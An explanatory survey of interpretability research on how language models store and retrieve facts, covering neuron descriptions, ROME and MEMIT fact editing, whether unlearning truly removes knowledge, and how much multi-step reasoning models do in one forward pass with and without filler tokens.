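
### How many neurons can people describe?

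The broader claim made in 2026 is that most neurons have a describable function, whether or not they store facts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Goodfire published in October, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. In this account, a network that runs short of neurons makes each one cover a broader concept, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, rather than packing unrelated things together.

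Cammarata attributes much apparent polysemanticity to neurons gradually expanding what they detect. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself". The phrase doesn't contain those letters in sequence, so the neuron's responses look unrelated without knowing the steps in between.

In many current models, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so the neuron can either add or subtract its vector. Each sign is called a "pole". Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B suggest that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Because these figures count poles rather than neurons, a neuron with two unrelated functions, one for each sign, counts as two poles with one function each. If the signs were independent, both poles would have one main function in only about 81% of neurons.

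The figure also depends on how weak an activation must be to be left out of the count. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which a strict judge might count as separate functions. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the number as a rough guide. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had rated about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. Some of the increase must come from better tools and newer models, and some from a looser standard for what counts as a single function.

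*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides firmer measurements from one mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each of the model's MLP layers consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

They first kept only the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen experts and set the others to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Next, they traced which earlier parts of the model drove each neuron and which later parts used its output, and grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one dominant mode. Exceptions included a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode.

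AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. A second model, given only a neuron's description, could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also guess the neuron's activation on each token. When Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and substituted these guesses in the range where it fires strongly, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

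The 73% result comes from the harder test. Random text is an easy comparison because the description "sport" would separate most baseball passages from it, but would not capture the distinction that mattered in the athlete study.

Average loss is also a poor guide to whether a model still has its rare facts. Suppose the average loss is 2, and one token in 200 depends on a rare fact. If the loss on those tokens rose from 0.2 to 3, the probability of the right answer would fall from 82% to 5%, but the average loss would rise by only 0.014, or 0.7%. So the weak activations that the test deletes could matter a good deal for rare facts even if deleting them barely changes the average loss.

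### More neurons in larger models

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply posted under a pseudonym in late November, repeated the first of these measurements on 23 open models. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at the same 2.9% and counted how many neurons each model had to keep for each token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed still rose about twentyfold.

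| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The reply also found that the 7.8% figure omits Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which processes every token and which Goodfire's test didn't touch. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, 12% were enough.

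The router could also make an expert's neurons look selective, because each expert receives only the tokens the router sends it. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the tokens instead. The author hasn't run this check on the model that Goodfire studied, where routing depends much less on the token itself.

Even if a model needs 286,000 neurons for a token, each one could have a clear function. But nobody can read 286,000 descriptions to explain one word, so an investigator would have to find the few neurons that matter for the question and show that the others can be ignored. The count includes neurons for everything that goes into the prediction, such as grammar and style, and most of them may have nothing to do with a particular fact.

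A description that works on ordinary documents may fail on unusual inputs, which are often the ones that safety researchers most want to explain. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked Goodfire to try inputs such as gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself.

### The neurons that contribute to one fact

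Even if most neurons can be described, the ones that produce a particular fact might not make sense together. Shone and Dunlap examined this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), as part of their work for Anthropic's fellowship programme. Earlier researchers had mostly described a neuron by the text that activates it. Shone and Dunlap also used a tool called the J-lens to translate what the neuron adds to the residual stream into words.

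One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B is easier to understand from its output than from its inputs. Its output has one obvious function, which is to add "John", both when the answer is the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when the answer is the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs that activate it mix computer security with the New Testament, and an automated description of them doesn't include "John".

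Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that their meaning stayed roughly the same across most of the model, which makes it easier to compare contributions from different depths.

They confirmed that facts are spread across many neurons, since the model usually got a fact wrong only after many neurons were changed. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, and the answer reached the output along several readable paths. This agrees with the additive account of the Colosseum prompt.

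Even when a neuron's contribution is readable, it may not be enough to identify the fact. The neuron that adds "John" would be active for a great many facts about people named John, so its activity is little help in determining which fact the model is recalling. That information lies in the combination of neurons.

Combinations also help explain how a model could store more facts than it has neurons without any neuron representing an arbitrary mixture of facts. If 1,000 neurons each stand for a property, such as "musician" or "born in Ohio", and each person activates 10 of them, there are about $10^{23}$ possible combinations. A combination only identifies the person, so the weights still have to link it to a birthday.

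In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) gives a theoretical argument for a similar division. The residual stream has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer has neurons and has to carry everything that passes between layers, so it needs more compression. Superposition in the neurons as well would add too much interference, and correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. If Linsefors is right, the overlapping directions are mostly in the stream, and neurons are a sensible place to look for readable parts. The argument applies to networks near full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't need to compress.

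### From readable parts to an explained lookup

To explain the lookup itself, an investigator would have to show how the weights turn a particular name into a particular answer, well enough to predict the answers for unexamined names. For the question about Obama's spouse in Qwen2.5-7B, the evidence from entity cells shows that a neuron in layer 2 fires on the name, and that activating this neuron makes the model more likely to answer correctly. It doesn't show how later layers connect the vector the neuron adds to "Michelle". If an investigator found that the vector strongly activates a later neuron whose output promotes "Michelle", the explanation would be complete for that fact, but it would only restate one row of the table in readable terms.

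That is roughly as much as the memorisation argument allows. No general principle makes Michelle Robinson the wife of Barack Obama, so a model can't derive that fact through intermediate states. The 2026 results weaken the stronger claim that the states inside a lookup can't have useful interpretations, at least for popular entities and facts that come with many related facts. They don't explain how five layers in Pythia assign 1,500 athletes' names to three sports, which an investigator would still have to show.

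The DeepMind team advised leaving the early layers as a black box. An investigator can treat the vector those layers produce for "Michael Jordan" much like an entry in the embedding table, then study which attributes it contains and how later layers use them. This doesn't explain how the facts are stored, but it provides most of what someone needs to explain an answer.

Another way to explain how an MLP stores facts is to build one that does, as Dugan and colleagues did by hand. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) have since found a simpler recipe, in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, and call it a constructive explanation rather than a mechanistic one. The recipe shows how every fact entered the weights, even if no single neuron is interpretable. A lookup can therefore have a short general explanation of how it encodes its table. Finding out whether training produces the same encoding in a large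 language model requires evidence from trained weights.

Finding a neuron that controls access to a fact is enough for many purposes, but the fact may be stored elsewhere. Suppressing the Obama neuron makes the model fail questions about Obama, but the weights that link Obama to Michelle may remain intact in later layers. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appear to block access to it without removing it.

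## Changing or deleting a fact to test where it is stored

An investigator who has found where a model stores a fact should be able to change it there. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, the model should place the tower in Italy but still give the right height for it and the right city for the Louvre. Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing and the best-known editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), in the same paper, and used ROME to test what tracing had suggested.

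### The rank-one edit

ROME treats the second weight matrix $W$ of one MLP layer as a linear associative memory. The key $k$ is the list of all the layer's neuron activations, and $W$ turns it into the value that the layer adds to the residual stream. Meng and colleagues' example changes the Space Needle's location to Paris, but the steps are the same for changing the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome.

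The investigator first needs a key that represents the tower. They put 50 short random snippets of text in front of "The Eiffel Tower", run the model on each, and average the neuron activations in a chosen middle layer at the last token of the name. The average, $k_*$, depends little on the words before the name.

The investigator then finds the value by keeping the weights fixed and searching for a vector $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Rome" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. The search also penalises vectors that change how the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still describes it as a tower.

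The last step changes $W$ so that it returns $v_*$ for $k_*$ and disturbs other facts as little as possible. Suppose $W$ already fits the stored pairs as well as a matrix can, meaning that it minimises the total squared error $\sum_i \lVert W k_i - v_i \rVert^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$W C = \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}, \qquad C = \sum_i k_i k_i^{\top}$$

The new matrix $\hat W$ has to minimise the same error while meeting the condition $\hat W k_* = v_*$. A Lagrange multiplier $\Lambda$, in this case a vector, enforces the condition and adds one term:

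$$\hat W C = \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top} + \Lambda k_*^{\top}$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second cancels the stored values and leaves $(\hat W - W)C = \Lambda k_*^{\top}$. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$, and choosing $\Lambda$ so that the condition holds, gives the edit:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k_*}$$

The term $v_* - W k_*$ is the difference between the value the investigator wants and the one the layer now returns. The row $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$ determines how much of that difference the edit adds to the layer's output for each key. A column times a row is a matrix of rank one, which gives the method its name. The investigator doesn't need a list of the model's facts, because the old values have cancelled out. Meng and colleagues estimated the covariance term $C$ from the model's activations on Wikipedia text.

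A layer with two neurons shows how $C$ protects other facts. Suppose the first neuron fires for 100 landmarks and the second fires for only one of them, the Eiffel Tower. The tower's key is then (1, 1), and the other 99 landmarks have the key (1, 0). Without $C$, the edit would divide the change equally between the neurons, so the layer's output for the Louvre would get half of the change meant to place the tower in Rome. With $C$, the formula puts the whole change on the second neuron, so the output for the Louvre stays the same. Real keys overlap in more complicated ways, so some of the change usually reaches other facts.

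Meng and colleagues tested the method by inserting 7,500 false facts, each into a fresh copy of GPT-2 XL. The first two columns below show how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The third shows how often it still gave the right answer the higher probability for similar subjects, which the edit should not have affected.

| Method | New fact | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
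|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22% | 25% | 78% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100% | 88% | 40% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99% | 49% | 70% |
| ROME | 100% | 96% | 75% |

The 100% in the first column is weak evidence about where the fact was stored. The search for $v_*$ finds a vector that produces the new answer, and the formula makes the layer return it, so the edit would probably work even if the layer had never held the old fact. The other two columns are more informative. When Meng and colleagues tried different tokens and layers, edits generalised best at the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers, roughly where causal tracing had found the largest effects. They took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stored facts.

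MEMIT, a later method from the same group, edits thousands of facts at once. Instead of forcing one new pair to fit exactly, it looks for the best overall fit to the old and new pairs. If the columns of $K_1$ and $V_1$ are the new keys and values, the least-squares solution adds

$$(V_1 - W K_1)\,K_1^{\top}\,(C + K_1 K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

to the matrix. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers.

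### Why a successful edit doesn't locate the fact

Meng and colleagues compared tracing and editing using averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared them one fact at a time. For 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers in a corrupted run and measured how much of the answer's lost probability came back. They then used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, editing one layer at a time. They scored each edit by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase.

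If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers where the tracing effect is largest. At layer 6, the default for editing GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. For many facts, the tracing effect was largest in layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet edits at layer 6 had an average score of 99%.

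Part of this could be a ceiling effect. Average scores were above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But the result held when Hase and colleagues scored paraphrases and similar subjects instead, and when they switched to GPT-2 XL. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and training the model to give the right answer on the same noisy input that causal tracing uses. Tracing explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variation in each of these cases.

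Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some do, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Causal tracing shows which activations carry the information, but it doesn't establish where changing the weights would work. Some researchers now skip tracing. For example, *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements in GPT-2 XL, applied ROME at a software library's default layer.

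An edit can therefore leave the old fact in place and add a new one that outweighs it. Suppose the layers that ROME doesn't edit add 3 points to the score for "Paris". The search for $v_*$ runs the whole model, including those layers, so it finds a vector that adds more than 3 points to the score for "Rome". The 3 points for "Paris" remain, so the model could still answer "Paris" on any prompt that activates the edited key only weakly.

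Reverse questions show more directly that some of the original fact remains after an edit. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ROME changes an association in only one direction, so editing the Eiffel Tower's location doesn't change which landmarks the model associates with Paris. Davidson and colleagues saw a similar effect with ordinary training, where models gave the new version of a fact but accepted both the old and new versions as correct.

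### Facts that should change too

Changing one fact usually implies changes to others. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call these ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They built test questions for thousands of edits and counted only edits that had worked and questions for which the model had the necessary facts before the edit. One example edit gives the musician Prince an invented brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The table shows how often GPT-2 XL answered correctly after ROME edits, averaged over three sets of facts.

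| What the test checks | Example | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Nicholas's sibling is now Prince | 26.5% |
| Facts about the new answer | The profession of Prince's sibling | 37.9% |
| Facts that lead to the subject | The sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 37.7% |
| Other facts about the subject | Prince's mother is still the same | 37.6% |

A fifth test used other names for the subject, such as Prince Roger Nelson. Every combination of model and method got at least 86.8% of these right. The sixth checked whether the model still named Prince's real siblings.

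Edits to well-known subjects had more logical consequences and went wrong more often. In GPT-J, ROME got 53.8% of these consequences right for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones.

Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures of ROME in each of three models and found that the model kept its old answer about the implied fact in 20–27% of them. In the rest, it gave a wrong or unrelated answer or replied with something like "unknown".

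The formula probably explains the low score for other facts about the subject. The key $k_*$ depends on the name and hardly at all on the question, because the model processes the name before the rest of the prompt. The edited layer therefore adds the same new vector whether the question concerns Prince's siblings or his mother. ROME's covariance term protects other subjects, but it can't separate two facts that share a key. The penalty on "Prince is a" protects only what the model recalls in response to that prompt.

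Some of the failures on chained questions might reflect the models' general weakness at combining facts. Cohen and colleagues checked what the models could do without edited weights by writing the new fact into the prompt after "Imagine that". The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 29 points higher on average this way than with ROME. It could evidently work out many of the new fact's consequences, so the edit is responsible for much of the failure. Shi's patching experiment supports the same conclusion, since it recovered many chained answers by supplying the new fact in a form the model could use.

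Cohen and colleagues tested models from 2023 and earlier, but the problem remains. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) proposes another method to address it.

### Many edits in a row

ROME was a tool for studying single facts, and its formula does not protect earlier edits from later ones. The covariance term $C$ comes from text that the original model processed. Unless the investigator adds each new key to $C$, the next edit can alter an earlier one, such as the edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome.

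Small errors can then build up. Suppose each later edit shifts the vector that the layer returns for the tower by 1% of its length. If the shifts point in random directions, the total shift grows with the square root of the number of edits, reaching 10% after 100 edits and 100% after 10,000. If they all point the same way, it reaches 100% after 100 edits. The same drift affects facts that nobody meant to edit, and eventually the layer's other computations.

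*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* cites earlier evidence that editing harms a model's general abilities, along with several attempts to prevent this. AlphaEdit restricts each change to directions that the keys of protected facts don't use. MEMIT-Merge handles batches with several facts about one subject, which conflict because they share a key but need different values. GRACE is designed for a long series of edits and stores them as separate keys and values in an added component, so even a useful, lasting edit provides no evidence about where the model had stored the original fact.

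### Deleted or only hidden

Deleting a fact is harder to check than changing it, because there is no new answer to look for. Developers use unlearning, a form of further training, to remove private or dangerous knowledge from a model. They usually judge whether unlearning worked by whether the model now fails questions on the subject.

Shone and Dunlap concluded that most of these methods appear to hide knowledge after testing publicly available models that had undergone unlearning for hazardous cybersecurity topics. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the details in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). On a test of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, some of the models chose the right letter only about 25% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the answers themselves. Of the 23 models,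 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

The knowledge was hidden in two main ways. In some models, text about cybersecurity acted like a trigger that disrupted internal processing. In others, the right answer seemed to form partway through the layers, and later layers suppressed it. The methods that looked most successful on the standard test mostly produced models of the first kind.

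*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) classifies some of the same methods differently. It counts knowledge as concealed if a prompt can bring it back and as erased if only a change to the weights can. By that definition, the unlearning method NPO erases knowledge, whereas Shone and Dunlap's evidence indicates that it suppresses an answer in late layers. The disagreement is partly about what "erased" means, since the paper acknowledges that light further training can restore some of what it calls erased. But its readout of the models' internal states also found no more trace of the unlearned facts than of facts the models had never known, so different ways of examining a model's internals can evidently give different results.

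*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* argues for a stricter standard, that the weights must no longer contain the information. Several kinds of evidence can help show whether a method meets this standard.

Wrong answers and refusals are the weakest evidence that a fact has been deleted. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, describe a Microsoft study in which standard tests suggested that a model had forgotten something, but other questions and prompts suggested otherwise. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. Changing only the final step that turns internal states into words can make the output reveal almost nothing about a fact, while the states contain as much about it as before. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* found that suppressing a single feature for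 French in Google's Gemma 3 stopped the model from writing French but left its understanding of French intact.

If a model still ranks the right answer above the wrong ones much more often than it would by chance, it has probably kept some of the knowledge. But recognising an answer takes less information than producing it, so a good ranking doesn't show that the model has kept the whole fact.

The strongest evidence that a fact was hidden rather than deleted is its return during a test that neither supplied it nor gave the model enough information to work it out. 凤凰网 cites a 2024 paper by Deeb and Roger in which accuracy on such facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. Since the facts didn't come from the test, they must have remained in the weights.

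Tests of this kind can also mislead. Feng, Xu and colleagues show in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some of them add substantial new information to the model, so that relearning looks like recovery. Test scores can overstate recovery too. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* examined six unlearned models and judged only 40–47% of the apparently recovered answers to be genuine. The others came with contradictory reasoning or broken text. Comparing the results with those of a model that never learned the facts would help to separate recovery from relearning and lucky guesses.

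Even after a stored fact is completely removed, the model might infer it from others. If the model forgets that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris but retains that the tower stands on the Champ de Mars and that the Champ de Mars is in Paris, it can work out the answer. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) therefore treats a fact as deeply unlearned only if the model can no longer infer it from what remains. This is the reverse of the ripple problem, where changing a fact should also change the facts that follow from it.

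Failing to find a fact in a large model doesn't prove that it was removed. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by studying two-layer networks small enough to read the stored knowledge directly from the weights.

### Checking a claimed edit

An investigator should compare the edited model with the original, using questions that the original answered correctly. For the Eiffel Tower's move to Rome, the checks would include these:

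| Check | Example | What a failure may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases and other names | Which city would you visit to see la tour Eiffel? | The edit works only for particular wordings |
| Implications | Which country is the tower in? | The model can repeat the new fact but not reason from it |
| Reverse questions | Which famous tower is in Paris? | A separate entry for the old fact remains |
| Other facts about the subject | How tall is the tower? | The edit overwrote more than the location |
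| Similar subjects | Where is the Louvre? | The change has spread to overlapping keys |
| Unrelated abilities | Can the model still write fluently and do arithmetic? | The edit damaged the layer's other work |
| Persistence | Do all these results hold after more edits or further training? | The old fact was only covered, or later changes overwrote the new one |

If someone also claims that the edit shows where the fact was stored, the investigator should repeat the edit in other layers. If it works equally well in most of them, it shows that the model can be changed at those layers, but not that the fact was stored there.

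## Measuring how much a model can work out in one forward pass

Researchers use the term "single-pass reasoning" for working out a multi-step answer without writing down any of the steps. For example, if a developer edits a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model needs a further step to say which country the tower is in. If it answers immediately, it has to take that step within a single forward pass. The number of layers limits how many steps a model can take this way, but current models seem to fall well short of that limit when they have to recall the facts from memory.

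### The limit set by depth

Within a forward pass, information only moves up through the layers. A result that forms in layer 20 can influence layer 21, but it can't return to layer 10, even if layer 10 holds the fact the model needs next. If each step takes one layer, a model with $L$ layers can take at most $L$ steps that depend on one another. Recalling a fact usually takes several layers, so the model can recall fewer than $L$ facts when each recall depends on the one before.

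Steps that don't depend on one another can run in the same layer. To add eight numbers, a network can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last two, which takes three rounds instead of seven. Some tasks that look sequential can be regrouped in the same way. If a prompt describes eight shuffles of five cups, a network can combine neighbouring shuffles before using the cups' starting positions. A chain of recalled facts is harder to regroup, because a model has to identify Russ's wife before it can look up her birthplace.

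William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made the limit precise by proving that a constant-depth threshold circuit can do anything a transformer can do in one forward pass. Each gate in such a circuit outputs 1 when enough of its inputs are 1. Longer inputs may need more gates, but not more layers of gates.

Their proof assumes that the transformer has a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and that the number of bits in each activation grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. An input of a million tokens would therefore allow some small multiple of 20 bits. Under a widely held conjecture, these circuits can't follow five cups through an arbitrarily long series of shuffles. Regrouping halves the series in each round, but a longer series needs more rounds, and the transformer's number of layers doesn't increase.

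The theorem describes what happens as inputs grow without limit. It doesn't say whether a particular model can chain three facts or thirty.

Chain of thought lifts the limit because every token the model writes goes back in at the first layer. Once the model has written the name of Russ's wife, the next pass can use all its layers to look up her birthplace. Writing $n$ tokens therefore lets a calculation pass through roughly $n \times L$ layers in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that an idealised transformer can solve any problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time, if it can write a polynomial number of intermediate tokens.

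### How depth and data grow with each step

A network with enough layers still has to learn to use them. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on questions that required two, three or four steps. The models learned to answer without writing out intermediate steps, but as the number of steps increased, the number of layers they needed grew linearly and the amount of training data they needed grew exponentially.

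As an invented example, suppose each extra step takes two more layers and ten times as many training examples. Going from two steps to four would then take four more layers but a hundred times the data. Yao and colleagues reduced the data requirement with curriculum learning, which arranges training examples from easy to hard, but couldn't remove it. They also argue theoretically that the extra depth is necessary.

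The linear growth matches the construction by Ravfogel and colleagues described earlier, in which the model looks up one answer per layer. The data requirement may grow exponentially because the number of different chains also grows exponentially with their length. Three chain lengths are too few to determine the growth rate precisely, and these small models learned only this task. But commercial models have dozens of layers, so a shortage of suitable training examples may limit them before a shortage of depth does.

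### Testing models in use

Outside researchers can't change the number of layers in Gemini or Claude, so they measure single-pass reasoning by asking multi-step questions and requiring an immediate answer. This works only if the model knows each fact and can't reach the answer by guessing or by the shortcuts described earlier.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, ran such a test in January 2026. For one two-hop question, the model has to name the element whose atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death, which means recalling 86 and then finding radon. For a three-hop question, it has to take Pushkin's age at death (37), find the US state that was 37th to join the union (Nebraska) and name that state's flower (goldenrod). Gemini 3 Pro answered the three-hop question correctly.

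Greenblatt gave each type of question enough possible answers that always guessing the most common one would score below 5%. He also avoided phrases such as "the 17th US president", which is so common that a model can treat it as another name for Andrew Johnson and skip a step.

The best scores came from prompts with filler tokens, which carry no information about the problem. In this test, the filler was a count from 1 to 300 placed after the question.

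| Model | Two-hop, no filler | Two-hop, filler | Three-hop, no filler | Three-hop, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, a much older model, scored 9.7% and 3.9%. Newer models weren't always better, as Claude Opus 4 outscored Opus 4.5. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance.

The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of each reply for the model, put 20 solved examples in the prompt, and marked a reply wrong if any reasoning came back with it. The scores could be too high if the service that relayed the replies dropped some of the reasoning, or too low if the unusual prompt made the model perform worse.

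Even so, 60% is a large advance on the models of 2024. In the test by Yang and colleagues, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only about 6% when the intermediate answer was a year. The intermediate answer is also a number in most of Greenblatt's questions, though the two sets of questions differ in other ways.

The scores fall faster than accumulated mistakes would explain. If Gemini 3 Pro got each step right 77% of the time, independently of the others, it would correctly answer 60% of two-hop questions, 46% of three-hop questions and 36% of four-hop questions. It actually answered 34% of the three-hop questions correctly and almost none of the four-hop ones. The comparison is rough because longer questions use somewhat different facts, but it suggests later steps are harder than earlier ones.

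Another of Greenblatt's tests helps separate chaining from recall. He gave Claude Opus 4.5 a table for each step, listing every possible input and its answer, so the model only had to match text in the prompt. When he repeated the problem and the tables, the model answered all the two- and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. Opus 4.5 therefore has enough layers for four dependent lookups. Its failure to answer four-hop questions from memory must have more to do with how many layers each recalled fact takes, or with where in the network the facts become available.

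### Facts side by side and facts in sequence

If depth limits what a model can do in one forward pass, it should recall two facts more easily side by side than one after the other. Greenblatt asked models to add numbers they had to recall, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which Euler died. The model can look up 92 and 76 at the same time and then add them to get 168. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both answered this question correctly in all 128 attempts.

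He then asked for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, which adds one step at the end:

| Question | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fact + fact | 89.0% | 85.7% |
| Element numbered fact + fact | 36.0% | 7.3% |

The second set was similar but left out atomic numbers as starting facts. Both models can recall the periodic table well, so the drop comes mostly from having to use it after the addition rather than directly from the prompt. Models were also better at adding several facts than at chaining the same number of them, though the advantage was smaller than Greenblatt had expected.

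The score also depends on which facts the questions use. When Greenblatt kept only the facts he thought were most prominent, the two-hop score of Claude Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. He guessed, with low confidence, that Gemini is unusually good at recalling obscure award winners. A score from one set of questions is therefore not a general measure of how far a model can reason.

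The scores also don't show how a model reached its answers. The number of hops describes the question, and the model's calculation may have fewer or more steps. A model that has stored a direct link from "37th state" to "goldenrod" needs only two lookups for the question about Pushkin. Conversely, many of the award questions ask for the winner in the year 1900 plus some number, so they include an addition that isn't counted as a hop. A wrong answer doesn't show which step failed, and finding out requires tracing the answer through the layers.

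Mathematics problems have no set number of hops, so measuring their difficulty requires another scale. *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (Greenblatt, 2025) uses the time a person would need. It has a model answer easy competition-style problems immediately, then estimates the human solving time at which the model gets half the problems right. Claude Opus 4.5 estimated the solving times for the median entrant in the AIME, an American school competition. These times are one model's guesses, so errors in them would carry over to the result. A problem that takes a person three minutes may also need few dependent steps, if most of that time goes on arithmetic that a network can do in parallel.

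### Why meaningless tokens can help

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, contain no information, but they give the model more positions to work with, each with its own residual stream. In "the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon", one dot's position can hold 74, another can hold 6, and a later one can combine them. Unlike written reasoning, the dots don't allow a longer chain of steps, because nothing the model works out in the top layers returns to the bottom. Every path from the question to the answer still runs upwards through the same layers.

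Filler has to come after the question, since each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, confirmed that filler placed before the question gave no benefit. They studied two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, neither trained to use filler. Earlier researchers had found that replacing a commercial model's written reasoning with dots didn't help, and that small transformers could learn to use dots only with special training. The ability to use filler seems to have emerged in larger models without anyone aiming for it.

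| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two recalled facts | 21% to 24% | 27% to 36% |
| Last letter of a recalled name | 61% to 70% | 69% to 75% |
| Solving a chain of equations | 31% to 61% | 18% to 36% |

On a simpler task, adding a given number to one recalled fact, filler made of dots, counting or the alphabet worked about equally well, raising DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to about 72%. Scrambled numbers or letters helped less, perhaps because they interfered with the task. Very long filler eventually lowered accuracy. DeepSeek V3 gained only slightly overall on two facts because, although filler turned about 9% of its answers from wrong to right, it must have turned others from right to wrong. A third large model, Qwen 3 480B, improved slightly on the letter task and not at all on addition.

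Brauer and colleagues first measured attention to find out what the extra positions were doing. Without filler, the position that produces the answer directed as much as 15.8% of its attention to the question in layer 40 of DeepSeek V3. With filler, that share fell to 3–4%, and 13–18% went to the filler instead. The filler positions attended to the question, so they acted as a relay between the question and the answer position.

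The researchers then applied the logit lens to the filler positions. When the model added two facts, the first fact was easiest to read at the earliest dots and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered incorrectly, both facts appeared but the sum did not, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

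For the equations, the same readout supports the view that filler adds width. Without dots, DeepSeek V3 worked through the intermediate values at the answer position, with earlier values in lower layers and later values in higher ones. With 25 dots, the values spread over many positions but kept the same order across layers. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

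Readable values might still be by-products that don't affect the answer, so Brauer and colleagues also ran a form of activation patching. They took pairs of questions, such as "the age at which Mozart died plus 93" and the same sum for someone else. They then copied what attention heads read at the filler positions from one run into the other and left everything else unchanged. The answer to the question they copied from rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking, and became the model's answer 13% of the time. For the equations, it rose from 236th to 15th, but became the model's answer only 6.4% of the time. The filler positions therefore influence the answer without fully determining it, as expected if the model can still read the question directly.

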